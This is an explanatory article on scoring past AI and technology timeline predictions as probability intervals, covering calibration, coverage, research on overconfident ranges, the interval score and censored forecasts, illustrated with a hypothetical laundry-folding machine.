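# Scoring old AI and technology timeline predictions as calibrated intervals

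## What does it mean to score an old prediction as an interval?

Forecasters have put dates on AI and other future technologies since at least the 1950s, and many gave a range of years instead of a single one. Scoring such a forecast as an interval means assuming that the forecaster assigned some probability to the true date falling within the range. With enough ranges, one can compare the share that contained the true date with the forecasters' confidence. Meteorologists developed much of this method for forecasts that state probabilities and can be checked against the next day's weather. Old technology forecasts seldom state probabilities, and few can be checked so easily.

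Suppose an engineer predicts in 2000 that a machine will fold a household's laundry without help "between 2010 and 2030". We can judge her range as a promise, a single date or an interval.

### A promise, a date or an interval

Most people would say the engineer was right if the machine arrives in those years and wrong if it does not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a public record of this kind. As he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he gave dozens of events a "no earlier than" year, a "by" year or both, and as the years pass he marks each one accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. His dates carry no probabilities, so a year he was almost sure of counts for as much as one he thought only slightly more likely than not.

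One can also reduce the engineer's range to its midpoint, 2020, and measure her error in years. Unlike the promise reading, this gives credit for a near miss, but it ignores the width of the range. "Between 2019 and 2021" has the same midpoint and gets the same score, though an engineer who names a three-year range claims to know much more.

Reading the range as an interval keeps its width and adds a probability. If the engineer was 80% sure of her range, she expected ranges like it to contain the true date about four times in five.

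| The machine arrives in | Promise | Single date (2020) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | kept | 1 year late | inside |
| 2029 | kept | 9 years late | inside |
| 2032 | broken | 12 years late | outside, as one range in five should be |

If the technology arrives in 2032 instead of 2029, a prediction read as a promise fails instead of succeeding, but the difference hardly matters to someone who measures from 2020. Scored as an interval, the prediction becomes a miss instead of a hit, but neither result is enough to judge the engineer without scoring more of her ranges.

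### The terms, with numbers

Suppose the engineer had written down her whole belief, giving the machine a 10% chance of arriving before 2010, a 50% chance before 2018, and a 90% chance before 2030. These years are the 10th, 50th, and 90th percentiles of her belief, and the 50th is also called the median. The span from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% credible interval, a range that she believes has an 80% chance of containing the true date. That 80% is the interval's nominal level. The same belief also yields a 50% interval, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which might run from 2014 to 2023. Statisticians usually call that span the interquartile range, or quartile range for short.

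In technology forecasts, a forecaster's median can lie far from the midpoint of her range, because an event can come only a few years early but may come decades late. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, gives an example in *Broad Timelines*, an essay Forethought published in March 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published his probabilities for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The midpoint of that interval is in the late 2030s at the earliest, so scoring him on the midpoint would hold him to a date he never gave.

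The remaining terms need outcomes, or at least several forecasts. If the engineer published twenty ranges at the 80% level and thirteen of them contained the true date, her coverage is 65%. Calibration is how closely coverage matches the stated level, and hers is poor. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), a guide to software for scoring forecasts, gives the standard that 50% intervals should contain around 50% of the outcomes and 90% intervals around 90%. A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow to meet this standard is overconfident, as the engineer is here. If nineteen of her twenty ranges had contained the true date, her coverage would have been 95% and she would have been underconfident, with ranges wider than she needed.

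Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are, so a five-year range is sharper than a twenty-year one. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of the predictions and the events, and sharpness as a property of the predictions only. A scorer can therefore measure sharpness on the day a forecast is made, but has to know the outcomes to measure calibration.

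### Why one forecast cannot show calibration

A single hit or miss proves little about a forecaster's calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster still misses with one 80% interval in five, and a poorly calibrated one might still hit with half of them. Thorarinsdottir (2021) explains in the lecture slides *Forecast evaluation I* that one forecast and one observation cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because calibration is about how often events happen across many forecasts.

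About eight of a calibrated forecaster's ten 80% intervals should contain the true date. If the ten outcomes are independent, the forecaster gets exactly eight hits only 30% of the time, and between six and ten hits 97% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the true date only 50% of the time still gets seven or more hits 17% of the time, so a score of seven out of ten doesn't reliably distinguish the two. A hundred intervals separate them clearly, because the calibrated forecaster will nearly always get between 72 and 88 hits and the overconfident one will rarely get more than 60.

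Those sums assume that forecasts are independent, and technology forecasts often aren't. If ten experts had dated the same laundry machine in 2000, all ten ranges would depend on one outcome. If the machine came late, most of them would miss together, so the misses would be weak evidence about calibration, as would ten hits. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work because forecasts are so often correlated. It is more sensible to look for signs of miscalibration, as Thorarinsdottir puts it, than to try to prove calibration.

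### Why coverage is not enough

If a forecaster answers every question about when an invention will arrive with "between tomorrow and the year 3000", the coverage of these ranges will be close to 100%, but they will be useless for planning. Requiring coverage to match the nominal level exactly doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who wants to look calibrated at 80% can give eight ranges that run to the year 3000 and two that cover only next Tuesday. Eight will almost surely succeed and two will almost surely fail, so the record will look perfect. A forecaster can also get this result without trying to game the score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that anyone can seem impressively well calibrated by predicting, with 50% confidence, that a fair coin will come up heads.

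Sharpness alone is no better, since a range one week wide is very sharp and nearly always wrong. Gneiting and colleagues propose a goal that combines the two: "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". They illustrate it with a simulation of 10,000 rounds, which can be pictured as days of weather. Each day has an observable state that determines where the outcomes centre, and the rest of the variation is random. The ideal forecaster centres each forecast on that state, while the "climatological" forecaster ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every day. Both are calibrated in the sense that matters for coverage. But given the spreads in the simulation, the climatological forecaster's 80% intervals are about 3.6 units wide and the ideal forecaster's about 2.6. Similarly, someone who gives every proposed machine "ten to fifty years" because past inventions took about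 that long might have excellent coverage while knowing nothing about any particular machine.

The same simulation includes a case that the three statisticians take from an earlier paper by Hamill. A teacher assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. One student always forecasts too high, one forecasts too low by the same amount, and one centres the forecast correctly but gives ranges 30% too wide. From those figures, the 80% intervals of the first two students contain the outcome about 75% of the time, and those of the third about 90%. The pooled coverage is almost exactly 80%, even though every forecast is faulty. The same can happen in a collection of old technology forecasts by many people, where the errors of optimists, pessimists and very cautious forecasters cancel out, so good pooled coverage does not show that any one of them was well calibrated.

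For these reasons statisticians also use scores that charge a forecaster for width as well as for misses.

### What old forecasts leave out

Unlike the engineer in the example, most real forecasters gave a range with no probability, and many of them predicted events that are vague or have not happened yet.

In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good dated the first "ultraintelligent machine", one that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, to "c. 1994 ± 10". Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down this and other early predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* Good's range runs from 1984 to 2004, but the prediction doesn't show whether he would have bet on it at even odds or at nine to one. In his later study of long-range forecasting, Muehlhauser found that forecasters mostly gave little or no sign of their confidence, and that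 those who did used words like "possibly" and "likely", which different people take to mean very different probabilities. He explains that this matters because a forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence but poorly if they claimed 90%.

Anyone scoring ranges that have no stated confidence level has to assume one, and the choice can change the result. Ranges that contain the actual outcome half the time are well calibrated if the forecasters meant them as 50% intervals, but badly overconfident if they meant them as 80% intervals.

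Vague wording can make a forecast hard to score even when its dates are clear, because someone has to decide whether and when the event happened, which forecasters call resolution. A 1964 forecast put "reliable weather forecasts" in use between 1972 and 1988, and Muehlhauser asks what accuracy would count as reliable. Another forecast from that year expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Some vague forecasts are still easy to judge because every reasonable reading gives the same answer, while some precise ones are hard to judge because data is missing. Researchers checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000 could find no source with figures for 2000 itself.

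The terms of a prediction can also change meaning before its deadline. Brooks uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble what he said would take longer but are not what people had in mind. In 2018 he wrote that driverless taxis would not serve fifty large US cities before 2028, and he meant cars with no human help at all. Existing services have remote staff who can give a car instructions. He now counts such services, which makes his prediction easier to refute, and he still expects it to hold. That is a fair way to handle the change in meaning, but he judges his own forecasts, and a less scrupulous forecaster could change the definition to make a prediction harder to refute.

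Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, has an especially unclear boundary. Forethought compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but has no clear edge for hikers walking into it. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether AGI has arrived, and he expects that people may have trouble naming the year it arrived even afterwards. A forecaster whose 80% interval ends in 2026 could therefore be right or wrong depending only on the definition of AGI.

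Some predicted events have clearly not happened. If no machine meets the engineer's description by December 2026, we know only that the date lies later, so her range is neither a hit nor a miss. Statisticians call such a forecast censored. If she had said "between 2010 and 2020", her range would already be a miss. Only misses can be recorded before the event happens, so they tend to enter the tally first.

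### Why the record matters now

People use the record of old predictions to support opposite conclusions about AGI. The familiar argument is that enthusiasts have overpromised since the field began, so today's early dates are probably too early as well. Muehlhauser started his 2016 study from that view. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives a recent example in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), which compares two of Musk's statements. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In August 2026, he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus sees one prediction with its date pushed back, and says reporters should examine Musk's record before they repeat him.

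That is a reasonable request, but it means judging Musk's predictions as promises. He gave single dates for two differently worded events that nobody has defined precisely, and his only measure of confidence was the word "probably." The complaint that he keeps moving the date can be fair, but it doesn't show how often a carefully stated 80% interval fails.

By contrast, Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters have lately expected too little progress. For some of his own predictions, he checks whether the outcome fell inside his interval.

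Ord defends wide ranges mainly on the grounds that well-informed experts still disagree by decades, and no one has good reason to dismiss the others' views. A summary of an interview with him, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, adds the historical argument that each time AI has passed what looked like the last test before human-level ability, it has turned out to lack some further ability. Ord also worries about forecasters naming a single year. Academics may intend it as a median, but Forethought warns that most people hear a deadline, and that when the year passes without the predicted event, they dismiss the forecaster and everyone associated with the view.

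Ord's own 80% interval for the arrival of AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026, with a median of 2038. A range that wide avoids the false precision he objects to, but unless such AI arrives before the spring of 2029, nobody will be able to count the interval as a miss until about 2126.

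## How confident was a forecaster who gave a range of dates?

Long-range forecasters seldom attached probabilities to their ranges, so a scorer has to choose a confidence level for them. The wording of a forecast narrows the choice a little. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments where people gave ranges for quantities the experimenters could check. Those ranges tended to contain the true value about half the time, whether the experimenters asked for near certainty or a casual guess.

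### Five ways to give a range

Stated percentiles leave nothing to choose, because they fix the nominal level.

A forecaster who writes "I would be surprised if it came before 2010 or after 2030" gives no probability, but the wording rules out low confidence levels, because few people are surprised when something with an even chance happens. If she means that each end has less than one chance in ten, she has given at least an 80% interval. If she means one chance in ten for both ends together, it is a 90% interval. Someone who is surprised by a one-in-five event at either end might be giving only a 60% interval. The writer Vernor Vinge used this form in 1993 for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. People also seem to give wider ranges when they think about what would be improbable, and *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) suggests asking for "improbable"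 upper and lower values for this reason. For this wording, 80% is a sensible first choice.

The meaning of "2020 plus or minus ten years" varies by profession. A physicist usually means one standard deviation either side, which covers about 68% of a bell curve. An engineer who quotes a tolerance means that almost nothing should fall outside it. Good's "± 10" for the ultraintelligent machine could mean either. Equal margins also leave too little room for a technology to arrive late.

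"Within twenty years" gives only an upper bound. The range starts on the day of the forecast, and its nominal level is the probability that the event comes before the deadline. In 2000, the engineer who forecast the laundry machine gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2018, 75% before 2023 and 90% before 2030. She could have said "within eighteen years", "within twenty-three years" or "within thirty years" while holding the same beliefs. A scorer who assumes her deadline has 80% confidence should treat it as her 80th percentile, whereas the top of a two-sided 80% interval is usually the 90th.

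A forecaster who writes that something "can" happen within twenty years has committed to even less. In an experiment reported in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), people who read that an upper value "can" occur accepted outcomes above that value as consistent with the forecast.

The last form is a panel's quartile range, which holds the middle half of the experts' answers. RAND, an American research organisation, used it in 1964 to report long-range forecasts from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which the experts saw a summary of earlier answers. A quartile range measures how much the experts' answers differed, so it shouldn't be read as a 50% interval.

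### One expert's doubt and a panel's disagreement

Suppose seven engineers had dated the laundry machine in 2000, each giving a median and a 50% interval.

| Engineer | Median | Own 50% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2016 | 2008–2028 |
| B | 2018 | 2010–2030 |
| C | 2019 | 2011–2031 |
| D | 2020 | 2012–2032 |
| E | 2021 | 2013–2033 |
| F | 2022 | 2014–2034 |
| G | 2025 | 2017–2037 |

The quartiles of the seven medians are 2018 and 2022, so the panel would publish a range four years wide. Each engineer's 50% interval is twenty years wide. If the engineers spread their probability evenly within each quarter of their distributions, each gives the published range a probability of between 8% and 13%. A reader who took the range as a 50% interval would give it at least four times the probability that any engineer did.

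When the seven engineers' beliefs are averaged into one, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average variance within their beliefs plus the variance between their central estimates. A bell-shaped belief with a twenty-year 50% interval has a standard deviation of about 15 years, and the standard deviation of the central estimates is less than 3 years. The engineers' disagreement therefore adds almost nothing to the combined standard deviation, which is only a little over 15 years.

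Experts can also disagree with each other far more than their individual ranges allow for. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004) asked twenty software professionals to estimate the work in a project, without the professionals knowing that their company had already completed it. Each gave a most likely figure and a 90% range. The middle half of the most likely figures ran from about 640 to 1,500 work-hours, a span of 860, while the median width of the individual 90% ranges was only 430. One project manager was 90% sure that the job would take between 268 and 332 hours. It had taken about 2,400, and two of the twenty ranges included that figure. This is weak evidence about calibration because all twenty estimates were for the same project.

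The professionals then formed five teams and agreed on joint estimates. Two of the teams' ranges included the actual figure because the central estimates had improved, not because the ranges had widened in proportion. A Delphi panel's answers may likewise converge over several rounds without any expert becoming more certain.

Economists can preserve both kinds of uncertainty. The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks each participant to divide probability among ranges for a quantity such as next year's inflation. Averaging the answers gives a distribution for the whole panel, as the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics explains. If a technology panel collected only one date from each expert, no later calculation can recover how unsure each expert was.

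### What people do when asked for a range

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard first reported in 1969 how badly people do at this task. Their paper, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, describes experiments in which students gave 98% intervals for several unknown quantities. Only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the intervals, but 42% did. Warning people about the problem did not make them widen their intervals enough.

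Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, tested whether people give ranges that are too narrow because they are asked for a probability. They put the same 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. One group answered as if a friend had asked, and chose how precise to be. For a historical date, they might mark a century, a decade or an exact year. A second group gave 95% intervals, and a third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The 95% group should have given much wider ranges than the others, but the widths did not differ significantly. To reach 95% coverage, the median member of that group would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide, and even the best member would have had to make them five times as wide. Making the range "2010 to 2030" five times as wide gives 1970 to 2070, which begins thirty years before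 the forecast was made.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Yaniv and Foster cite a study by Russo and Schoemaker in which business managers gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own industries and did about as badly as lay people. Jørgensen and colleagues checked estimates from real software projects. In three commercial projects, developers gave a minimum and maximum effort for each activity, understanding that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside that range. In thirteen student projects, teams gave 90% ranges. An informal online quiz, Messy Matters' *Yes, You Are (Maybe) Overconfident*, repeated the general-knowledge test with similar results.

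| Who gave the ranges | Level requested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Alpert and Raiffa | 98% | 58% |
| Casual answers, Yaniv and Foster | none | 55% |
| Plus-or-minus answers, same study | none | 45% |
| 95% intervals, same study | 95% | 43% |
| Managers in their own industries | 90% | 38–58% |
| Commercial software projects, Jørgensen and colleagues | "very unlikely" to fall outside | 21–44% |
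| Student software projects, same study | 90% | 62% |
| Online quiz, Messy Matters | 90% | 41% |

The 55% for casual answers is slightly inflated because that group could choose a scale that covered every possible answer. Excluding those choices, the figure is 46%.

A scorer who assigns a nominal confidence level to a range needs to know how sure the forecaster felt, and coverage only shows how often forecasters were right. Teigen and Jørgensen asked people directly how sure they felt in five experiments on general-knowledge questions. People who had produced "90%" intervals sometimes put their confidence in them at 50% or less. Even fewer of the intervals contained the answer, so people were still overconfident, but by much less than the 90% label suggests.

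Software estimators also seem to ignore the confidence level they are given. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 computing students for a range at the 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% level, with each student seeing only one level. The 99% ranges were slightly narrower than the 50% ranges, though they should have been nearly four times as wide if the 50% ranges were correct. A decade later Jørgensen (2014), in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, repeated the test with 62 professional developers, who were paid their normal fees. Those asked for 98% confidence gave a median minimum of 110 hours and a median maximum of 210, and those asked for 80% gave 112 and 176. Relative to the estimates, the 98% ranges were about a tenth wider, although past errors on real projects implied that they should be 2.5 times as wide. Jørgensen concludes that the developers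 ignored the level, and that this explains narrow ranges better than overconfidence does.

The results vary. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Budescu and Du found in 2007 that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were well calibrated and 50% intervals were too wide. That pattern also fits people who barely adjust the width of their intervals to the requested confidence level, but it puts the natural confidence level of a range closer to 70% than 50%.

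### Why the ranges are narrow

This is partly because listeners prefer narrow ranges. In an earlier experiment, Yaniv and Foster told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140 to 150" or "50 to 300". Ninety per cent preferred the first, though only the second contained the true number. Jørgensen and colleagues found a similar preference when they showed 37 software managers the records of two imaginary developers who both claimed 90% confidence. One gave narrow ranges that contained the actual effort in three of five tasks, and the other gave wide ranges that contained it in four. Thirty-five of the managers preferred the developer with the narrow ranges.

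A forecaster who gives a narrow range risks being judged wrong, but only once the outcome is known. In a study by Teigen and colleagues, people who were told how far a flood had reached rated forecasts mainly by whether that distance fell inside the range. A geologist who had given a range with 50% probability was rated 3.2 out of 7 for correctness when the flood went beyond it. One who had given a wider 90% range that included the result was rated 6.1, although the two forecasts were compatible. Yaniv and Foster point out that forecasters get credit for being informative immediately but get credit for accuracy only later. Someone who predicts the date of an invention thirty years ahead may never get credit for accuracy.

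Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer, and found that those who knew little often gave more precise answers than their confidence justified because they wanted to say something useful. When people could answer "don't know", they didn't have to choose between a useful answer and one they were confident in. Experts don't have that option on a panel that requires everyone to give a date. Soll, Palley and colleagues write in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people know there are gaps in their knowledge but don't know how to widen their distributions to account for them.

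Professional forecasters are also overconfident. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which experts were on average 53% confident and right 23% of the time. *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (Axios, 2024) reports the economist Marco Del Negro's finding that forecasters in the same long-running survey did fairly well in the near term but were overconfident a year or two ahead. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players are among the few groups that avoid overconfidence. Jørgensen and colleagues credit this to making many similar predictions and getting quick feedback, both of which people who predict the dates of inventions lack.

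### Inferring confidence from words

Some old forecasts contain a word such as "likely", and researchers can ask readers what probability it conveys. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, applied this idea to fourteen political forecasts, including two declassified US intelligence estimates. They listed 237 predicted events, and several readers estimated the probability that the forecasts implied for each one, setting aside their own opinions. Other people, who had not seen the forecasts, judged whether the events had happened.

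The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.70 among the three who read everything, though one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. When two judges ruled on the same event, they agreed 79% of the time. For the 187 events that could be settled, the inferred probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points. Of the 51 events to which readers gave a probability of about 90%, 41 happened.

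Hindsight might have affected readers' answers, since they read eleven of the documents after the forecast period. Lehner and colleagues therefore had them read three others in advance. Calibration was about the same, which is reassuring, though three documents are not many.

A scorer could use the same procedure for date ranges by showing the original text to several readers who don't know the outcome and averaging the confidence levels they infer. The average would show how readers understand the forecast, which can differ from what its author believed. Lehner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes how, before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of succeeding and told President Kennedy that it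 had "a fair chance of success". Muehlhauser wants to see the method tested more before relying on it. Readers also have little from which to infer a confidence level when a forecast says only that something "will be in use between 1972 and 1988".

### Is a bare range an interval at all?

Perhaps a forecaster who wrote "between 1972 and 1988" was using a convenient phrase and had no probability in mind. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people who are unsure make guesses broad enough to have a good chance of being right but narrow enough to be informative. For example, someone asked who will win the Republican nomination may say "Trump" without being overconfident, even though "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be correct. By the same reasoning, a forecaster whose sixteen-year range missed may have chosen it because it was more informative than a wider range,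 despite being less likely to be right.

The experiments support much of this objection. If we scored every bare range as an 80% interval and found 50% coverage, we would learn little about technology forecasters in particular, because students guessing the height of Everest get similar results. But people can give an informative range and still have some probability in mind, and Teigen and Jørgensen's results suggest that 50% is a fair starting point for a bare range.

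Readers can also learn something about the likely error from the width of a range. Yaniv and Foster found correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 between the width and the size of the error, so people who claimed to know a date to the decade were seldom wrong by a century. Jørgensen and colleagues found no such link in software projects after adjusting for the size of each task. Some of the earlier correlation may therefore exist only because larger quantities have both wider ranges and larger errors. The same could be true of date ranges, since distant forecasts tend to have both.

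Because the forecaster's true confidence level is unknown, the safest course is to score the same ranges at 50%, 80% and 90% and see which conclusions hold at all three levels. The table does this for three possible records, each made up of twenty bare ranges about independent events.

| Ranges containing the true date | Read as 50% | Read as 80% | Read as 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | too narrow | too narrow | too narrow |
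| 11 of 20 | about right | too narrow | too narrow |
| 16 of 20 | too wide | about right | a little low, perhaps by chance |

Five hits indicate overconfidence at every confidence level, since even calibrated 50% intervals would produce five or fewer only about 2% of the time. Whether eleven hits indicate overconfidence depends on the level. Calibrated 80% intervals would produce eleven or fewer only 1% of the time, but eleven is an ordinary result for 50% intervals. A critic who calls forecasters with eleven hits overconfident therefore has to show that they meant their ranges to have a better than even chance of containing the date.

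The direction of the misses doesn't depend on the forecasters' confidence level. If fifteen ranges missed, and in twelve of them the technology came after the range had ended, the forecasters mostly expected it too soon. This comparison doesn't work for forecasts like "within twenty years", which have only an upper bound and so can miss only if the technology comes late.

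## How is a date range scored when the event has happened, or has not happened yet?

After choosing a confidence level for a range, the scorer compares the range with what happened. The simplest rules ignore the confidence level and most of the information in the range. A better score uses the confidence level and penalizes both width and error. For events that have not happened yet, scorers can use methods from medical statistics, where researchers often have to analyse a study while some patients are still alive.

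### Midpoints and windows

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Some predictors had given ranges and others single dates, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, which would turn Good's "c. 1994 ± 10" into 1994. If a predictor gave a year with 50% probability, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's date. Human-level AI had not arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala mostly used the dates to compare the predictions with each other. Single dates make that comparison easier but discard the width of the ranges.

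In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) scored forecasts whose outcomes were known. A forecast that gave a range succeeded if the event happened within it. For a single date, Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast horizon in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Mullins also measured each error in years from the predicted date or the midpoint of the range, counting errors as positive when the event came late.

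The success rule doesn't account for the width of a range or the size of a miss. It can also penalise a forecaster for giving an explicit range. Suppose two people made forecasts in 2000, one for "2020" and the other for "between 2018 and 2022". If the event comes in 2025, the first forecast succeeds, because the rule allows it six years either way, and the second fails.

Stated probabilities have little effect on the result either. Mullins counted forecasts of 60% or more as predictions that the event would happen and forecasts of 40% or less as predictions that it wouldn't, and excluded the rest. Forecasts of 60% and 95% therefore get the same mark.

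A different weakness of the error in years is that it can be calculated only for events that happened. If four of the ten inventions a forecaster predicted arrive a year late and the other six never arrive, her average error is one year. The six count as failures in her success rate but don't affect her average error.

### Testing coverage

To test coverage against the nominal confidence level, the scorer calculates how often a calibrated forecaster would get so few hits by bad luck. If the ranges are independent, the chance of exactly *k* hits in *n* ranges is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where *p* is the nominal confidence level and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* ranges hit. A binomial test adds up the chances for *k* and every smaller number of hits.

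A calibrated forecaster who gives twenty 80% intervals would get thirteen or fewer hits about 9% of the time and twelve or fewer about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% threshold, twelve hits would be evidence that a forecaster's ranges were too narrow, but thirteen would not.

### The interval score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by saying what they believe. Counting hits is not proper, because a forecaster can always do better by widening her range. The standard reference is a 2007 paper by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, which includes a proper score for intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for people who forecast epidemics:

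interval score = width + (2/α) × distance missed

Here 1 − α is the nominal level. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each year by which the event misses the range adds 10 points to the score. Lower scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work uses this convention, although Gneiting and Raftery counted higher scores as better.

Suppose the engineer's 80% range for the laundry machine is 2010 to 2030 and a more cautious colleague's is 2005 to 2045.

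| Range | Machine arrives in 2024 | Machine arrives in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2030 | 20 | 20 + 10 × 6 = 80 |
| 2005–2045 | 40 | 40 |

The engineer scores better if the machine arrives in 2024, because her range was half as wide. If it arrives in 2036, the penalty for missing by six years is larger than the benefit of her narrower range.

Because of the factor of 10, the engineer can expect her best score if she gives an honest 80% interval. Moving the end of her range from 2030 to 2031 adds 1 to her score for certain. It also saves her 10 if the machine arrives after 2031, so the change is worthwhile only if she gives a late arrival more than a one-in-ten chance. She should therefore end the range at her 90th percentile and, by the same reasoning, start it at her 10th. The trick of giving ranges that run to the year 3000 no longer works, since one that starts in 2026 scores 974 even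 when it contains the true date.

A forecaster can have better coverage than another and still get a worse interval score. Bracher and colleagues compare two models that forecast US flu levels one week ahead in the 2016/17 season. One model's 80% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes, and the other's contained all of them. The first model's coverage was closer to 80%, but the two models' intervals were about equally wide, and the penalties for the first model's misses were large enough to give it the worse score.

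For old forecasts, the result also depends on the confidence level the scorer assigns. Each year by which a range misses adds 4 points at the 50% level, 10 at 80% and 20 at 90%. If the laundry machine arrives in 2034, the engineer's range scores 36, 60 or 100 at those levels, while her colleague's scores 40 at all three. Her score is better than his if both ranges are treated as 50% intervals, and worse if they are treated as 80% or 90% intervals.

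A forecast such as "within twenty years" has only an upper end, so it needs a score for a single percentile. If a forecaster wrote this in 2000 and the scorer reads 2020 as the 80th percentile, the penalty is 0.2 points for each year the event is early and 0.8 for each year it is late. An event in 2010 therefore scores 2, and an event in 2030 scores 8. The interval score is the sum of two such scores, one for each end of the range, multiplied by 2/α.

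### Events that have not happened

Forecasts of events that have not happened are censored, like the records of patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers can't simply leave these patients out, because they are often the majority.

Some date ranges can be partly scored before the event happens. If an event has not happened by the end of 2026, the range 2010–2020 is a miss. As an 80% interval, it already scores at least 70, with 10 for its width and 10 for each of the six years since 2020. Each further year without the event adds 10. The range 2010–2035 can't yet be called a hit or a miss. It will score 25 if the event happens by 2035 and more if it happens later.

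To compare such forecasts now, a scorer can use the method in Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. They cut off the forecast at the same date as the data and then apply an ordinary proper score. For a date range, this means replacing every year after 2026 with 2026, both in the range and in the outcome. These are the results for 80% intervals when the event is still missing:

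| Original range | Range after the cut | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 70 |
| 2010–2035 | 2010–2026 | 16 |
| 2010–2100 | 2010–2026 | 16 |
| 2030–2050 | 2026–2026 | 0 |

The range 2030–2050 gets a perfect score for now because its author did not expect the event before 2030. The scorer has to make the same cut at the present year for events that have already happened. If the event had come in 2015, the range 2010–2035 would also score 16 instead of its full width of 25.

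The ranges that end in 2035 and 2100 get the same score because nothing that has happened so far can separate them. Jonkers and colleagues show that no choice of score can overcome this limit of the data. In their example, a study that follows patients for two years can't test a prediction about the fifth year without a further assumption.

Filling in missing outcomes from the forecaster's own probabilities can rank a worse forecast above the true one. An example is counting a pending range as 60% of a hit because the forecaster still gives it a 60% chance. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores that use the forecast in this way, in simulations where they knew the true probabilities. In one of the four set-ups, several of these scores ranked the true forecast last of five, behind four designed to exploit them. The scores that treated missing outcomes the same way for every forecast always ranked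 the true one first.

The method also assumes that the cut-off date is independent of when the event happens. A scorer meets this condition by fixing the date in advance, but breaks it by deciding to review old AI forecasts in the week after a breakthrough.

### Deadlines with a probability

Some forecasters give a probability that an event will happen by a certain year. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

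If the laundry machine has not arrived by the end of 2026, the engineer's 50% forecast for arrival before 2018 scores 0.25 and her 75% forecast for arrival before 2023 scores 0.56. Her 90% forecast for arrival before 2030 will score 0.01 if the machine arrives in time and 0.81 if it doesn't.

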